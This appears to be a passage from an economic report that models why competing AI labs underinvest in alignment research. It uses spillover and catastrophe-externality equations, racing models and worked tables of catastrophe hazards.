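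Tsoy's analysis of a language-model supplier and its competing business customers shows how demand for safety affects the supplier. The customers might be travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer travellers' questions. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The supplier doesn't bear this harm directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

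The model has four stages. The supplier decides how much safety training to do. It then negotiates a fee with each business. The businesses decide how much extra safety training to do for their own purposes, and finally they compete for customers. More training data makes accidents rarer, but with diminishing returns. The cost of accidents for each unit sold is

b / N^β

where N is the effective amount of safety data, b is the cost with one unit of data, and β measures how quickly more data helps. If β is 1, twice as much data halves the cost.

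A business that makes its chatbot safer lowers its own costs and can take customers from the others. Tsoy's equations imply that its profit rises by more than the whole industry's profit does, by a factor of

(2 + s(f − 2)) / (2 − s)

where f is the number of competing businesses and s measures how similar their products are, from 0 to 1. With five businesses and a similarity of 0.5, the factor is 2.33. For every dollar the industry gains, the business that invested gains $2.33 and its competitors lose $1.33. If β is 1, each business aims for about 50% more safety data than would maximise the industry's total profit.

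This is the basis for Tsoy's conclusion that competition generally leads these businesses to invest more in safety. But the investment that maximizes the industry's profit may be too little for its customers. In the same example, the businesses choose about 3% less safety data than would be best for companies and customers combined. If their products are more alike, with a similarity of 0.8, they choose about 9% more than would be best for both. Neither figure includes accident harm that the businesses do not pay for.

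Stronger competition can also reduce safety investment. With a similarity of 0.5, going from two businesses to five cuts each one's target amount of safety data by about 17%, because each has lower sales over which to spread the cost. This is the fixed-cost problem that Trout describes. The decline stops once there are enough businesses for the supplier to do all the safety training itself.

The supplier may still invest too little, because it has to share the gains from its training with each customer when it negotiates the fee. Suppose it gets half of the gains through a flat subscription and needs four times as much data to double the effect on its customers' tasks. As long as the customers still do some training of their own, the supplier will collect only a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profit. The customers would be better off if they all paid the supplier to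 do more, but they can't arrange this because each negotiates separately.

Tsoy's results are a good reason to doubt that labs neglect every kind of safety work. Even a supplier with no liability invests in safety if its customers suffer from accidents and will pay to avoid them. But he deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks, and a customer such as a travel agency has little reason to pay for a lower chance of a disaster that would mostly harm people who don't use the agency.

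The results also depend on the supplier keeping what it learns. When Tsoy considers several competing suppliers, they charge lower fees but invest as much in safety as before. A supplier can still charge extra for a safer model because its competitors' models have not improved. If its safety methods leaked, customers could get the same improvement elsewhere, and the supplier would earn little or nothing extra for having developed them. A lab can therefore charge for safety only while it stays ahead and customers can tell that it is ahead. Trout thinks that ordinary users can judge the everyday reliability of chatbots fairly well, partly because of public rankings of how often models invent facts. Business customers find it much harder to judge the risks of using a complex and fast-changing system throughout their operations.

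### What labs publish and withhold

The available counts of labs' publications cover AI research in general. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts 969 papers on generative AI from Google DeepMind, 64 from OpenAI and 62 from Anthropic, with the last two figures adjusted for authorship. Those two figures understate how much knowledge OpenAI and Anthropic have released. In research on safety and reliability, Anthropic and OpenAI had the most citations, followed by Google DeepMind, and each had far more than any of the leading universities in the comparison.

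The same study found some evidence that companies and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. This fits the work of Arora and colleagues, which suggests that a lab will publish less as competitors make more use of its science. But the figures do not show whether alignment papers also declined, and a single year's change could have other causes. There seems to be no published count of the labs' alignment papers for 2025 or 2026. Counting the findings the labs withheld would be even harder, because outsiders do not know what exists.

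Labs still release some alignment work. OpenAI published its deliberative alignment method around the start of 2025. Later that year, it and Anthropic tested each other's models for alignment problems, and OpenAI published its findings. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had agreed to share information. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and notes that very few details of how the sharing works are public. Some safety knowledge may therefore reach most of the large labs without appearing in any paper, but xAI, which is not on the list, does not receive it.

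Labs may also withhold findings for reasons other than profit. Felstead argues that they worry about antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, and that even an unfounded fear of prosecution could stop them from working together on safety. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators to explain what kinds of cooperation the law allows.

Even a complete count of alignment papers would be hard to interpret. A lab that publishes half as many papers as before may be doing the same research and keeping more of it secret, or it may be doing half as much research. More secrecy would increase the share of the benefit the lab keeps, and so its incentive to invest, although other labs would learn less. A cut in research would be the underinvestment that the spillover argument predicts. To tell which has happened, you would need to know how much the lab spends on alignment research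 as well as how much it publishes.

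## One equation for both failures

A lab deciding how much alignment research to do faces both failures at once. Their effects can be multiplied only if the lab loses nothing when a rival causes a catastrophe. In an earlier example, five labs could each use half of one another's findings, and the lab that paid for a finding kept a third of the benefit. If that lab would also bear a quarter of the damage from a catastrophe it caused, and none of the damage from a rival's, its private share would be a quarter of a third, or about 8%. If a rival's catastrophe would also harm the lab, its share is larger, because findings that leak to rivals also protect it.

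A small model gives the right answer for any mix of losses. It is an illustration made for this report, and its inputs are round numbers, not estimates.

### The model

There are N labs, alike in every way. Each can use all of its own research and a fraction θ, the spillover rate, of each rival's. A lab's usable knowledge, k, is therefore

k = its own research + θ × the research of all its rivals

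Knowledge lowers the lab's hazard, h, which is the probability that its system causes a catastrophe:

h = h0 × e^(−k)

Here h0 is the hazard of a lab with no alignment knowledge. Each unit of usable knowledge removes 63% of the remaining hazard, so the first unit lowers a 10% hazard to 3.7% and the next lowers it to 1.4%. Jones uses the same curve for the part of extinction risk that spending can remove, and Gan uses it for safety knowledge that labs build up month by month.

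When the hazards are small, their sum is close to the probability that at least one lab causes a catastrophe. For three labs with hazards of 1% each, the sum is 3% and the exact probability is 2.97%.

If a lab's own system causes the catastrophe, the lab loses l + m, where l is its own-cause loss and m is its shared loss. If a rival's system causes it, the lab loses only m. Society loses D in both cases.

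Published models of AI races often include only one of the two kinds of loss. In the game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company that takes risks may lose all its winnings, but its rivals keep theirs, so every loss is an own-cause loss. In Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, the damage falls equally on all competitors. In Gan's model, too, a catastrophe at one lab wipes out what every lab stood to gain. Real labs face both kinds of loss, and the mix determines how much the spillover matters.

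### Deriving the private share

Let one lab do slightly more research while the others carry on as before. For each unit it adds, at the margin:

its own hazard falls by h

each rival's hazard falls by θh

total hazard falls by h × [1 + θ(N − 1)]

The expression in square brackets measures how far the research reaches. It equals 1 if nothing leaks and N if everything does. Society loses D whichever lab is responsible, so it values the whole reduction at D:

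social benefit = D × h × [1 + θ(N − 1)]

The lab values the reduction differently. Its shared loss becomes less likely when any lab gets safer, but its own-cause loss becomes less likely only when the lab itself does:

private benefit = l × h + m × h × [1 + θ(N − 1)]

The private share, ρ, is the private benefit divided by the social benefit. The h cancels, which leaves

ρ = (1/D) × [m + l / (1 + θ(N − 1))]

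The two hypothetical labs described earlier are special cases of the equation. For the secretive lab, which could lose $20 billion in a $1 trillion catastrophe, θ and m are both zero, so ρ is 20 divided by 1,000, or 2%. For the fully liable lab with four rivals, l equals D, m is zero and θ is 1, so ρ is one fifth, or 20%.

Because h cancels, the formula holds for any curve on which knowledge lowers the hazard, not just the exponential one, as long as the labs are alike.

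You can also write the private share as two factors:

ρ = (l + m)/D × [m + l / (1 + θ(N − 1))] / (l + m)

The factor (l + m)/D is the fraction of the damage that a lab bears when its own system is responsible. It measures the catastrophe externality and contains neither the spillover rate nor the number of labs. The rest of the expression measures the further reduction from the knowledge spillover. This part equals 1 when θ is zero, because no knowledge leaks.

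Jaffe and colleagues called the market failures in clean technology "analytically distinct but linked". The same is true of the two failures here, which are linked because l appears in both factors. If a court could make the lab pay more in damages, l would rise and the lab would bear more of the harm it caused. But a larger part of its losses would then depend only on its own safety, so the spillover would discourage its research more.

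### When every loss is shared

If l is zero, the spillover factor equals 1 for any θ and N, and the private share is m/D. Knowledge can then leak to every rival without widening the gap between private and social benefit.

This happens because the lab would lose the same amount whichever system caused a catastrophe. If that loss is $100 billion, lowering a rival's hazard by one percentage point is worth $1 billion to the lab, the same as lowering its own hazard by one point. The lab therefore has no reason to regret that a rival can use its findings.

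The rivals still benefit without paying, but they would also do so if the lab kept its findings secret and made only its own system safer, because a catastrophe at that lab would harm them too. Their benefit is therefore already part of the catastrophe externality and should not be counted again as a spillover.

Extinction is the clearest case, because no court would be left to award damages and no competitor would survive to profit from the ruin of the lab that caused it. If extinction were the only danger, knowledge spillovers would be a poor explanation for underinvestment in alignment. They explain more of it when an accident would ruin one lab and leave the others in business.

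### Three labs and a $100 trillion catastrophe

In the worked example there are three labs, and each can use half of what the others learn. If a lab's own system causes a catastrophe, the lab loses $1 trillion, made up of $900 billion in own-cause loss and $100 billion in shared loss. The damage to society is $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world economy produces in a year. Each lab's hazard is 10% before any research, and a unit of research costs $10 billion.

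With three labs and a spillover rate of one half, the expression 1 + θ(N − 1) equals 2, so one lab's research lowers total hazard twice as much as it lowers the lab's own. In billions of dollars,

ρ = (1/100,000) × (100 + 900/2) = 0.55%

The externality factor is 1% and the spillover factor is 55%.

Each lab keeps adding research until one more unit is worth only the $10 billion it costs:

h × (900 + 2 × 100) = 10

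This gives a hazard of 0.91% at each lab and 2.7% in total. Society would want the labs to continue until

h × 2 × 100,000 = 10

which gives 0.005% at each lab and 0.015% in total. The hazard that the labs accept is about 182 times the best level, and 182 is 1 divided by 0.55%. With the exponential curve, this always holds: a private share of one half doubles the hazard, and a share of one tenth multiplies it by ten.

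The table shows what happens if you correct one failure, both or neither. Correcting only the spillover would mean that each lab counts a catastrophe at a rival as a $1 trillion loss to itself, the same as a catastrophe of its own. Correcting only the externality would mean that each lab bears all of the $100 trillion in damage it causes. No liability rule could achieve that in practice, because no lab has $100 trillion.

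| What changes | Total hazard | Research per lab | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.7% | $12 billion | $2.7 trillion |
| Labs value rivals' safety like their own | 1.5% | $15 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Each lab bears all the damage it causes | 0.03% | $35 billion | $30 billion |
| Both | 0.015% | $38 billion | $15 billion |

The labs do nearly a third of the best amount of research, even with a private share of only 0.55%, because the early units remove so much hazard that even a lab with a tiny share of the benefit pays for them. The research they leave out would still be worth far more to everyone else than it costs, since another $78 billion in total from the three labs could prevent about $2.7 trillion in expected damage.

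The size of the spending gap depends heavily on the exponential curve. Tsoy, who studies everyday chatbot errors, assumes that the cost of accidents falls more slowly as safety data accumulates. If the hazard in the example followed a slower curve of that kind, such as h0/(1 + k), each lab would again spend about $12 billion, but the best amount would be about $219 billion. The total hazard would be 9% instead of 0.7%. The private share would still be 0.55%, and correcting the externality would still help more than correcting the spillover. Nobody has enough data on catastrophes to know which curve fits alignment research better.

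### Dividing the blame

The share of the excess hazard that each failure causes depends on which one you correct first. Correcting the spillover first lowers the total hazard from 2.7% to 1.5%, which is 45% of the possible improvement. Correcting it after making the labs bear the damage lowers the hazard from 0.03% to 0.015%, which is less than 1% of the possible improvement.

Gan has the same difficulty separating the contest from the risk that one lab's speed imposes on others. In his main scenario, removing the contest first closes about 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing labs and coordinated ones. Removing it after making each lab count all the hazard from its own research closes 39%. He reports the average, 65%. The same averaging here would assign 23% of the excess hazard to the spillover and 77% to the externality.

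Ratios are more informative because they hardly depend on the order in which the failures are corrected. Correcting the spillover divides the hazard by 1.8 if you do it first and by 2 if you do it last. Correcting the externality divides it by 91 if you do it first and by 100 if you do it last.

### How much the inputs matter

The starting hazard, h0, changes how much each lab spends but not the hazard it ends up with. If h0 were 20% instead of 10%, each lab would spend another $3.5 billion and still end up at 0.91%, because the point at which more research is no longer worth its cost does not depend on where the hazard began. This is helpful because expert opinion varies so much. According to Lawfare, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the risk of an extinction-level event between 10% and 25%, while the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts it above 50%. Those figures presumably allow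 for some safety work, so they are not estimates of h0.

Research may also be unable to remove some of the hazard. If half of each lab's hazard were unavoidable, as in Jones's starting case, every total in the table would be 15 percentage points higher. The gaps between rows and the private share would not change, because labs and society would still be deciding only about the removable part.

The cost of research has a direct effect. At $20 billion a unit, every hazard in the table would double.

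*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* estimates that Anthropic is worth about $1.75 trillion, so $1 trillion is the right order of magnitude for what a lab can lose. The split between own-cause and shared loss is much less certain. A disaster might bring down one lab while its competitors took over its customers, or it might lead governments to shut down the whole industry. If each kind of loss were $500 billion, the private share would rise to 0.75% and the total hazard would fall to 2%. If the whole $1 trillion were shared, the hazard would fall to 1.5%, the same as if the labs valued their rivals' safety as much as their own.

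### Smaller and larger catastrophes

The externality dominates the example because the damage is a hundred times what a lab can lose. Every leading lab could bear the loss from Trout's $20 billion accident, so the result there would be very different. In the next table, the damage varies, but a lab can still lose $900 billion plus $100 billion. The middle row uses $16 trillion, an estimate of Covid-19's cost to the United States that Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites in arguing that no AI company could pay for the worst disasters. An AI system might help someone release a more destructive virus.

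| Damage to society | Private share | Total hazard, neither corrected | Only the spillover corrected | Only the externality corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 55% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| $16 trillion | 3.4% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 0.19% | 0.09% |
| $100 trillion | 0.55% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 0.03% | 0.015% |

Without any correction, the labs do the same amount of research in every row, because their owners have the same amount to lose. Only the amount society would want changes. In the $1 trillion row, a lab already bears all the damage it causes when its own system fails, so the whole gap between 2.7% and 1.5% comes from the spillover.

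The same is true of smaller accidents if a lab's loss shrinks in line with the damage. The two corrections lower the hazard equally when the damage is about $1.9 trillion. Above that, making labs bear the damage lowers the hazard more, and its advantage grows with the damage.

So people who disagree about which failure matters more may be imagining different disasters. Someone who worries about an AI system disabling a power grid for a week has good reason to care about spillovers, but the externality is much more important for someone who worries about a pandemic or the loss of human control.

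### Equal labs, fixed speed and no contest

Assuming that all the labs are alike simplifies the algebra, but it can hide a large spillover. A finding does the most good where the danger is greatest, which may be at a rival. If each of the two rivals in the example had ten times the hazard of the lab that did the research, that lab's private share would fall from 0.55% to 0.18%. Its benefit in dollars would rise, because safer rivals would also protect it from the shared loss, but everyone else's benefit would rise much more.

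The labs in the model also cannot choose how fast to develop AI. Gan makes the opposite simplification, letting labs choose their speed but holding their safety effort fixed. In his main scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept the same speed, the probability would fall to 63%. But the labs respond by putting more of their computing power into capability research, so the probability falls only to 66%. If real labs behave this way, they would lose some of the safety gains in the tables by moving faster.

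In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more pessimistic result about speed. They study two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety advances at a fixed rate. In one version of their model, both firms may race at full speed even when safety advances almost as fast as they do.

The model also leaves out the race between labs, so research costs a lab only money. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and a firm that spends more on safety is less likely to arrive first. If each unit of research in the three-lab example also reduced a lab's expected winnings by $10 billion, the total hazard would double to 5.5%. The lab's lost winnings would not be a loss to society, because another lab would win the prize instead.

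Alignment research can also bring a lab commercial benefits that offset some of its cost. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that legitimate safety research can advance a model's capabilities, and that outsiders find it hard to tell safety research from capabilities research. If half of the $10 billion came back to the lab as revenue from a better product, the lab would continue alignment research until the total hazard was 1.4%. The hazard would be higher than that if the better product were also more dangerous.

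## How more developers change the catastrophe externality

When another company begins to train frontier models, it adds one more system that could cause a catastrophe. It also takes customers from the existing labs, so each of them has less to lose if a catastrophe happens. Each lab has less influence over the total risk, because its own caution doesn't make the newcomer careful. The race to be first also becomes harder to win.

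All of these changes can make a catastrophe more likely, but only the smaller stake and the loss of influence affect the catastrophe externality. Both reduce what a lab gains from its own restraint, compared with what everyone would gain if all the labs held back together. An extra system adds risk even if every lab behaves as before, and the contest gives labs a separate reason to hurry.

### Smaller stakes and less influence

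A variation on the three-lab example shows how much the smaller stake matters. The labs are now worth $3 trillion in total, divided equally, and a lab loses its entire value if its own system causes a catastrophe. No findings leak, so spillovers don't affect the calculation. A catastrophe still does $100 trillion of damage to society. Each lab does research until its hazard multiplied by its value equals the $10 billion cost of another unit of research.

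| Number of labs | Value of each lab | Share of the damage a lab would bear | Hazard at each lab | Total hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 trillion | 3% | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| 3 | $1 trillion | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| 5 | $600 billion | 0.6% | 1.7% | 8.3% |

If each of the five labs were still worth $1 trillion, the total hazard would be 5% instead of 8.3%. So the two extra systems raise the hazard from 3% to 5%, and the labs' smaller stakes raise it from 5% to 8.3%.

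Even so, most of the externality doesn't depend on the number of labs, because a single lab that owned the whole industry would still ignore 97% of the damage. Some of what a lab's owners could lose also doesn't shrink when they have competitors. The founder of one lab among ten would die in an extinction, just as the founder of a monopoly would.

A lab's influence on the total hazard is harder to estimate because it depends on its rivals' hazards. When hazards are small and separate, a lab that lowers its own hazard by one percentage point lowers the total by almost one point, however many rivals it has. Its influence falls when the rivals are likely to cause a catastrophe anyway. If each of four rivals had a hazard of 20%, there would be a 59% chance that at least one caused a catastrophe, and the same precaution would lower the total by only 0.41 points. Economic models of AI races disagree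 about whether more labs make each lab more reckless, largely because they make very different assumptions about this influence.

### When only the winner's safety counts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that the first lab to build a powerful AI ends the race, so only the winner's safety matters. Each lab has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the lab with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster, and every lab gets nothing.

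The labs also differ from ordinary competitors in how much they mind losing. This is measured by a number called enmity, e, which is 0 if a lab does not care who succeeds and 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) points out that the disaster hurts all firms equally in this model, as it might if governments responded by banning the technology completely.

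The simplest case is one in which no lab knows anyone's capability, including its own. A lab that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the lab. The cut also adds ε to the probability of disaster, but only if the lab wins, which happens with probability 1/N. The lab stops cutting when the gain and the cost balance:

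s × e/μ = 1/N

The probability of disaster is 1 − s, which works out as

1 − μ/(e × N)

or zero if μ is at least e × N. With μ and e both equal to 1, the probability of disaster is 50% for two labs, 80% for five and 90% for ten.

Adding labs weakens the incentive for safety here only because each lab has less influence on whether the winning AI is safe. Lowering safety by a given amount raises a lab's chance of winning as much against nine rivals as against one. But a lab with nine rivals probably won't win, so it has little reason to worry about how safe its AI would be.

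More labs also raise the danger when everyone's capabilities are public. If each lab knows only its own capability, the effect of adding labs depends on μ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking. With enmity at 0.5, going from two labs to five raises the probability of disaster from 56% to 72% when μ is 1, but lowers it from 3% to 1.3% when μ is 5. In this version only weak labs take risks, and a weak lab is less likely to win when more labs are in the race.

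The assumption that labs that lose the race are harmless fits a future in which the first lab to succeed quickly takes control of events. It fits the present industry less well, because several labs now run systems of similar capability and any of them could cause an accident.

### When the most reckless lab sets the risk

During the Second World War, some physicists feared that an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Nobody knew whether any explosion would do this, or how large it would have to be, and the danger depended on the largest bomb anyone set off. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) uses this case to introduce a model in which the most reckless competitor determines the risk for everyone.

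Economists call this a weakest-link problem. A sea wall, for example, protects an island only up to the height of its lowest section. Jack Hirshleifer found in 1983 that people provide considerably more of this kind of protection than of ordinary public goods. Polborn adds a contest, which tends to reduce the protection people provide.

In his model, each lab decides how loosely to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI more powerful and the lab more likely to win the contest, but a catastrophe follows if any lab crosses an unknown threshold. A lab that is stricter than its loosest rival therefore lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer. This gives it a strong incentive to loosen its restrictions to match, so all the labs end up equally loose, even if some care much more about safety than others.

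They could all end up with no restrictions at all, since no lab could lower the risk by holding back alone. Polborn concentrates on the safest outcome that can last. The lab that values winning most determines where that is, because it is the first to want looser restrictions than everyone else. If the risk rises in proportion to looseness, his formula for the probability of a catastrophe can be written as

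αv(N − 1) / [αv(N − 1) + N(N + v)]

The symbol v is the value of winning to the lab that most wants to win, divided by what that lab would lose if a catastrophe happened instead of an ordinary defeat. A v of 0.1 means the prize is worth a tenth of that loss. The symbol α measures how decisive a small advantage is in the contest.

| Value of winning (v) | Decisiveness (α) | Two labs | Five labs | Ten labs |
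|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 6.7% | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 30 | 42% | 32% | 21% |
| 100 | 3 | 60% | 70% | 71% |

In this model, a single developer would take no risk. The first row shows that the danger is greatest with two developers and falls as more join, because each lab then gains less by loosening its restrictions. When α is 3, a lab that loosens its restrictions by 1% raises its chance of winning by 0.75 percentage points against one rival but by only 0.27 points against nine. Its loss from a catastrophe hardly changes, because, as Polborn puts it, "dead is dead", no matter how many others die. In the second row, all the labs value survival ten times as much as victory, yet two competing labs still accept a 42% chance of catastrophe.

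The third row reverses the pattern. It describes a lab for which a catastrophe is hardly worse than losing the race, such as one whose shareholders would lose nearly everything either way and do not count their own deaths as a loss. A catastrophe would mostly deprive these shareholders of their chance at the prize, which shrinks as more labs compete. Polborn recognises this effect and rules out large values of v, arguing that almost nobody would accept a coin toss between any prize and the end of the world. That is reasonable for extinction, which would kill the owners too, but the third row may be the better guide to a disaster that ruins companies and leaves their owners alive.

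His result also depends on which labs join, because it assumes that the value that the keenest lab places on winning stays fixed as the number of labs rises. With α at 3, adding a third lab similar to the first two would lower the probability of catastrophe from 6.7% to 6.1%. Adding one that valued winning twice as much would raise it to 11%, because the first two labs would loosen their own restrictions to keep up.

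In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the most advanced technology alone also determines the risk, but firms lose only profits in a catastrophe. Two firms each decide when to stop development for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, competition can push the technology only to the point where a firm would rather stop than advance further, even if its rival stood still. A footnote extends the argument to any number of firms. Applied to an example in which firms compete for shares of a growing prize, the extension implies that five firms could push the technology about 23% further than two, because a firm with a fifth of the market has more to gain from an advance, relative to what it already earns, than a firm with half.

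### Can a shared danger hold labs back?

Rivals that would share the loss from a catastrophe have a common interest in avoiding it, which may or may not be enough to slow them. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the same two economists model firms that can pause and restart while safety research catches up. Both firms race forever if the danger is low, but if it is high enough, racing is no longer worthwhile, and the leader pauses until either safety or its rival has caught up. The leader does this without a law or contract requiring it, and even though neither firm takes harm to the public into account.

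*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion, that even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe does not deter labs from deploying first. The risk appears in every lab's payoff and cancels out when a lab compares deployment dates.

These results are consistent because a lab's incentive to pause depends on whether pausing would reduce the danger. A leader that controls the most advanced technology can lower the risk by pausing, so a larger risk gives it a stronger reason to do so. But a lab that expects to face the same danger whoever deploys first gains nothing by waiting. More labs are likely to be in that situation as more reach the frontier, although neither model tests this directly, and the first includes only two firms.

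### Racing when the prize is not worth the risk

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, including Polborn, find that more firms make the race more dangerous. In Polborn's earlier model, a lab's only loss from tighter restrictions was its competitive edge. In the newer model, safety also uses up resources that could have gone to speed, and the industry has a fixed pool of them. When more firms split that pool, more of it goes to speed, so artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

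They also identify a critical number of firms, above which achieving AGI is so dangerous that its expected value to a firm turns negative, but the firms race anyway. One of the economists, Wioletta Dziuda, explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Suppose winning the race to AGI is worth $1 trillion to a lab's owners, and a catastrophe would cost them $2 trillion, counting the value they place on their own lives. If AGI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, building it has an expected value of minus $500 billion, so a lab with no rivals would not build it. But if nine other labs are going to build it regardless, a tenth lab faces an expected loss of $1 trillion even if it stays out. Joining gives it a one-in-ten chance of winning, which is worth $50 billion if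 joining does not change the danger. Joining therefore benefits its owners as long as it raises the probability of catastrophe by less than about 2.4 percentage points.

The lab in this example fully understands the danger, and its owners would suffer from it, but with more developers they can avoid less of it by holding back. This may help explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it, as the Harris School of Public Policy suggests. The same reasoning would lead them to support rules that bind everyone, because such rules could remove a danger that no lab can remove alone.

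Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, extra resources lower the risk, possibly because firms have enough to invest in safety as well as speed. Above it, they raise the risk.

### Gan's hurdle for one more month

Gan defines the hurdle as how much safer a month of delay would have to make the world before a lab would accept the delay. His model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to put into capability research, while its safety effort stays fixed. All the labs lose if any of them causes a catastrophe.

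The value of a month, V, is how much one extra month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the hazard added up over the whole takeoff period. If V is 1% a month, one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.01. Delay helps because safety knowledge has more time to accumulate, although the labs also keep dangerous systems in use for longer.

When one lab speeds up enough to arrive a month earlier, it compares a cost with a gain. Gan assumes that each of the N labs produces one Nth of the industry's hazard, so the cost is only

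V/N

The gain has two parts. Money that arrives a month sooner is worth more by the monthly discount rate, r. The lab is also more likely to win the prize. In the model, each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against any one rival by e^κ, where κ measures how strongly the contest rewards an early arrival. The total gain, as a fraction of what the lab already expects to earn, is

r + κ(N − 1)π/N

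where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The lab stops speeding up when the cost equals the gain. Multiplying both by N gives the hurdle:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

It helps to split the first term and write the hurdle as

V = r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π

The first part, r, is the ordinary cost of waiting. A rule that set one pace for all the labs to maximise their joint profits would include only this part, because an equal delay leaves each lab's chance of winning unchanged. The second part, (N − 1)r, comes from the harm that each lab's speed does to its rivals, which Gan calls the hazard externality. The last part comes from the labs' contest to win.

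His main scenario has three labs and sets r at 0.25% a month. It sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The prize is worth three times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins, which makes π one half. The next table shows the hurdle for two, three and four labs.

| | Two labs | Three labs | Four labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of waiting, % a month | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
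| Hazard externality, % a month | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Contest, % a month | 4.5 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Hurdle, % a month | 5.0 | 8.3 | 10.6 |
| Computing power spent on capability research | 11% | 50% | 95% |
| Length of the takeoff period | 27.7 months | 18 months | 14.6 months |
| Probability of catastrophe | 53% | 75% | 81% |

Three racing labs will accept a month of delay only if it adds 33 times as much safety as they would require if they acted together. Four labs put everything into capability research except the 5% reserved for safety in the model.

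This hazard externality is much narrower than the catastrophe externality. It includes other labs' losses but not the public's, so it disappears if there is only one lab. Even if labs worth a combined $3 trillion coordinated perfectly, they would ignore 97% of a $100 trillion catastrophe. The 0.50% in the table is therefore a poor measure of how much harm labs impose on the public.

### If every new lab brings its own hazard

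The rising hurdle depends on the assumption that adding labs that work at the same pace does not change the industry's total hazard. Under this assumption, a fourth lab reduces the share of the hazard that each lab controls from a third to a quarter. Gan chose the assumption to isolate how labs react to one another. It is not meant to describe the physical danger, since a real new lab would not make the existing labs' systems safer.

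He therefore also fixes each lab's hazard at its level in the three-lab scenario. An extra rival then no longer reduces the danger that a lab creates by speeding up, so the externality stops raising the hurdle. Without the contest, the hurdle stays at 0.75% a month for any number of labs. The contest adds most to the hurdle when there are three labs. By his formula, the whole hurdle is about 7.5% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five.

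The labs may therefore slow down a little as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five, because each new lab is another possible source of catastrophe. The externality also remains, because each lab now endangers more rivals, and the best pace for the labs as a group is therefore slower. With six labs, a common rule would accept a month of delay if it lowered the hazard by 0.125%, half the reduction needed with three labs.

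Of the two assumptions, a fixed hazard per lab seems more realistic. It changes the conclusion, because extra labs then raise the risk mainly by adding their own hazards rather than by making each lab more reckless.

### How one lab's restraint affects the others

A lab's influence also depends on what its rivals do when it slows down. In Gan's main scenario, one of the three labs cuts its capability research to the level that would be best for all of them. The other two reduce their capability research from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three made the same cut as the first lab, the probability would fall to 6%. When only one lab makes the full cut, the three achieve only 27% of that reduction, even though the other two also cut back.

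When there are more labs, one lab slowing down slightly is less likely to make its rivals slow down too. They do so only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins, where N is the number of labs. That multiple is 3 for three labs, 8 for four and 15 for five. If the prize is worth less than that, the rivals have reason to speed up, because the prize has become easier to win.

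Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about restraint. In their model, when a firm credibly commits to safety, its rivals slow down, and the firms can all end up better off. The disagreement matters to a lab considering a pledge, but neither result comes from observing how labs have responded to one another.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest?

When Gan removes the contest from his model, the labs still choose their own pace, but the prize goes to one of them at random, regardless of which arrives first. In the main scenario, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, compared with 6% under full coordination. The reduction closes 91% of the gap between 75% and 6%, which is the figure given earlier for removing the contest first.

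If the externality goes first, the probability falls from 75% to 33%, which leaves only the last 39% of the gap for the contest.

The order matters because the contest and the externality multiply each other. With three labs, a lab that counts only a third of the hazard will accept three times as much danger for the same gain in its chance of winning. The labs would spend 0.33% of their computing power on capability research without the contest, 3.1% without the externality, and 50% with both.

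Gan takes the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as the upper end of a range. He repeats the calculation for a less dangerous technology, with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed.

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Hurdle for racing labs, % a month | 8.3 | 1.7 |
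| Gap closed by the contest, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Gap closed by the contest, removed second | 39% | 20% |
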